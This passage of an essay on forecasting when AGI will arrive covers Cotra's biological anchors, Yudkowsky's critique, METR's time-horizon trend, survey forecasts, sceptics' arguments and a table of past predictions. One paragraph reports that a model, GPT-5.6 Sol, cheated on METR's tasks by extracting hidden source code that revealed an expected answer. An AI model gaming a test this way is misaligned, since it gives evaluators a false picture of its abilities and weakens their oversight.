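If a brain performs roughly 10^15 calculations a second, as Cotra assumed, it performs about 10^24 in 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Her figure for a lifetime is 10,000 times higher, partly because engineered systems are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. At the other end of her range, her figure for evolution is close to the least demanding of Shulman and Bostrom's simulations.

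The three middle rows for brain-sized networks differ in how long it takes a model to get feedback on its performance. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one that is learning to run a company may not get it for years. Cotra considered this delay the largest source of uncertainty.

She then estimated when somebody could afford each amount, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and more efficient methods. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the report, she put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

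Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that forecasting AGI from biology is a mistake. He argued that the computation needed for AGI depends on how much people know about building one, and that biology doesn't tell us this. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought comparing computation was no better, because a brain and an AI would use it so differently.

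He also objected to assuming that better methods reduce the computation needed at a steady rate. If they only halved it every two or three years, someone using the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its computing power, which he did not believe. Because knowledge accumulates, he expected estimates based on current methods to mostly overestimate the computation needed.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports that *effective computation*, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips, grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had expected about 3.6-fold. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but methods improved threefold a year and she had expected about 1.3-fold. She had relied mainly on a study of how much less computation researchers needed over time to match a 2012 image-recognition system, and progress on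 that easy, already solved task was much slower than at the frontier.

A crude calculation shows how much the assumed growth rate affects the forecast. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 calculations, and the anchor with the largest weight required 3 × 10^11 times as many. Closing that gap takes about 21 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but 11 years at 10.7-fold growth, which gives 2031. In 2025 John Crox put the observed growth rates into a later model by Davidson, which had given a median of 2043, and got 2030.

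Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast depended on something she knew little about. If the shorter forecasts of 2026 are correct, he was also right to expect AGI sooner than she did. But Astral Codex Ten points out that he expected a break with existing methods, which hasn't happened, and that progress has been fairly smooth and measurable. A better estimate of one growth rate would have corrected most of the error in Cotra's forecast.

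### Extending a trend

Other forecasters extrapolate from what AI systems can already do. The non-profit METR records how long people take to do tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates of the length of tasks that several models could manage: about 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now manage tasks of about a working week, and that this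 length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, or between five and six doublings. At the present rate, models would reach tasks of that length about 20 months after Astra, in the middle of 2028. At the seven-month doubling time that METR measured in 2025, they would reach them around the start of 2030.

Extending the line in this way assumes that no barrier lies ahead. If work lasting months depended on an ability that present training doesn't produce, such as remembering early mistakes, the line would flatten, and nobody could have predicted this from the earlier points. The necessity premise could still affect a trend forecast if the missing ability turned out to need a human-like mechanism.

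The measurements themselves are uncertain too. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. For example, the model had extracted hidden source code that revealed an expected answer.

Critics doubt that METR's measure means much, even when it is precise. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that the tasks are unrealistic, because a computer can score all of them and none involves working with other people. Witkin also complains that METR timed only a few people, who were unrepresentative. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 post on Gary Marcus's newsletter, objects to using human working time as the scale of difficulty. This objection has some force because models have such uneven abilities. A model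 may easily do a task that takes a person a day, yet be unable to do one that takes two minutes.

METR's newer tests support part of the criticism. Its researchers asked models to design tests of AI systems and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can reward a model for code that runs more easily than for good judgement about which research to pursue. In the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say that the abilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

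Records of real work give much shorter horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI to calculate the length of task on which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. He found it was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after correcting for badly specified requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's trend were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

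What this does to a forecast depends on whether the ratio stays the same. A constant ratio of 33 is five doublings, a delay of about 18 months at METR's latest rate. Naam thinks the gap is widening, and in that case the delay could be many years. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some evidence of quick progress at lower reliability. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight. They did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on the shorter ones, so the length they could handle at that reliability had at least doubled in seven months. (The tasks that staff chose to give them may also have changed.)

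The trend could also speed up if AI helps to build better AI. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI, though people still directed the work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index used to measure improvement covers easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate the gains, and that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

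### Forecasts in late 2026

Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from now, in Greg Brockman's view, to mid-century or later. Much of the difference comes from how forecasters define AGI.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects rapid progress once AI can automate AI research. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group guessed that this automation would begin in earnest at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months, though perhaps not by METR's measure. Taken literally, the current trend reaches a horizon of three weeks in spring 2027 and three months by the end of that year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that METR's Anthropic report led many people to shorten their forecasts, and that METR's own team had not expected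 substantial acceleration.

The forecasting site Metaculus asks its users when two versions of AGI will arrive. In late July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the median forecast was August 2028 for the weaker version and October 2032 for the stronger. The weaker version has to pass a typed conversation test and do well at school mathematics, a reading puzzle and an old video game. The stronger one also has to use a robot to assemble a complicated model car from a kit. The two forecasts, made by much the same people, are more than four years apart, and the robot task probably explains some of that gap.

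The Forecasting Research Institute set a higher standard in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), requiring AGI to be better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it did, the experts' median date was 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, was 2047. The experts' two figures together imply only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so quoting "2050" alone overstates their confidence.

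The wording of a survey question can affect a forecast as much as the standard set for AGI. In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked nearly 2,800 AI researchers when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the forecast did not reach 50 per cent until 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is better evidence of how the respondents make forecasts than of how AI will develop.

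### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Marcus argues that the gains from larger models were never a law of nature. In an October 2025 talk reported by R&D World, he compared them with Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, which he says ran out. He called GPT-5 "just okay" and said models still fail when a problem differs from those they trained on. He still recommends hybrid systems, because "the mind has parts".

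His prediction that progress would fade hasn't held up well since. METR's estimates rose from three hours for GPT-5 to about a working week for GPT-6 Astra in 13 months. His complaint about unfamiliar problems has held up better, as the models' failures at judgement and housework suggest.

LeCun disagrees about how to reach human-level intelligence. The French magazine Alliancy quoted him in September 2026 as saying that language models are "not a viable path" to it. He thinks a machine must learn how the physical world behaves, largely from sensory data such as video, so that it can predict the results of its actions. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and received about 10^15 bytes through the optic nerves, some 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models.

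The calculation is weaker evidence than it seems, because people born blind receive none of that data and reason as well as anyone else. But LeCun could be right about robots even if he is wrong about other kinds of work. In the two-route formula, he would lower o for language models without raising r very much, since a machine that learns from video need not copy a human mind.

Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away because he expected agents to need years of work on memory, continued learning and reliability. He drew on his experience with self-driving cars at Tesla, where each further reduction in errors took about as much effort as the one before. An agent that gets each step of a 100-step job right 99 per cent of the time finishes without a mistake in 37 per cent of attempts, and one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time does so in 90 per cent.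 Agents can find and correct some of their mistakes, so they would fail less often than this calculation implies. OpenAI's figures still fit his view that agents are not yet reliable enough, since its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves its models.

Some sceptics argue that physical limits on computing stand in the way of AGI. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist who works on making models run efficiently, argued that moving data on a chip takes more and more time and energy compared with calculating, that chip designers have used up most of the easy improvements, and that only a year or two of useful scaling remained. Another computer scientist, Dan Fu, replied that developers were using only a fraction of the capacity of existing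 chips and had yet to train models on the largest new clusters.

Current AI chips perform very roughly 10^12 calculations per joule. At that efficiency, and with the methods of 2020, the 3 × 10^34 calculations of Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor would use as much energy as the world consumes in about 50 years. If methods improve threefold a year until 2030, the requirement falls by a factor of about 59,000, and 16 large power stations could supply the energy in a year. That would still be a vast project, and it would be infeasible if methods stopped improving. The physical limits on chips therefore matter a great deal to a forecast, but mostly in combination with how fast methods improve, which physics does not determine.

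Physics doesn't make the brain the best possible design either. Yudkowsky says the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the theoretical minimum for its computation, so it would be astonishing if evolution had found the only workable way to arrange it. He is answering an imagined critic who says a computer may have to simulate the brain down to each neurotransmitter molecule, because the brain is our only proof that general intelligence is possible. Still, at 20 watts and 10^15 calculations a second, a brain does about 50 times as many calculations per joule as today's chips.

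In its Anthropic report, METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It also said it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in this conclusion.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | It took 40 |
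| Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a person can within 20 years | Not by 1985, and not by late 2026 |
| Moravec, 1988: human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers reach 10^13 operations a second | The supercomputers arrived in 2008, but not the AI |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: an AI that can improve itself to superhuman intelligence, most realistically by 2020 | Did not happen |
| Forecasters recruited by Jacob Steinhardt, 2021: about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022 | 50 per cent |
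| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2022: gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2030 (experts) or 2035 (superforecasters) | July 2025 |

Early optimists such as Simon expected broad ability too soon, while recent panels expected high test scores too late. Both errors are possible because the forecasts covered different kinds of work. Benchmarks consist of well-defined problems with checkable answers, the kind of work on which current training brings the fastest improvement. Simon's forecast covered any work a person can do, which includes nursing, running a school and deciding which problems are worth solving. A forecaster who considers only Simon's error will distrust every early date, while one who considers only the mathematics panels' error will expect everything to arrive ahead of schedule.

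Progress has outpaced even the trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in early 2025. At the trend's rate of one doubling every seven months, the best models would have reached six to seven hours by September 2026. METR's estimate for Astra is about 40 hours, though on a revised set of tasks.

Yudkowsky quotes a joke by the writer Charles Platt that people always predict AI will arrive thirty years from whenever they are speaking. Cotra's 2020 report, with its median of about 2050, fits the joke. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who knew the joke, gave specific dates in a 1993 speech to a NASA conference. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that range has not yet passed.
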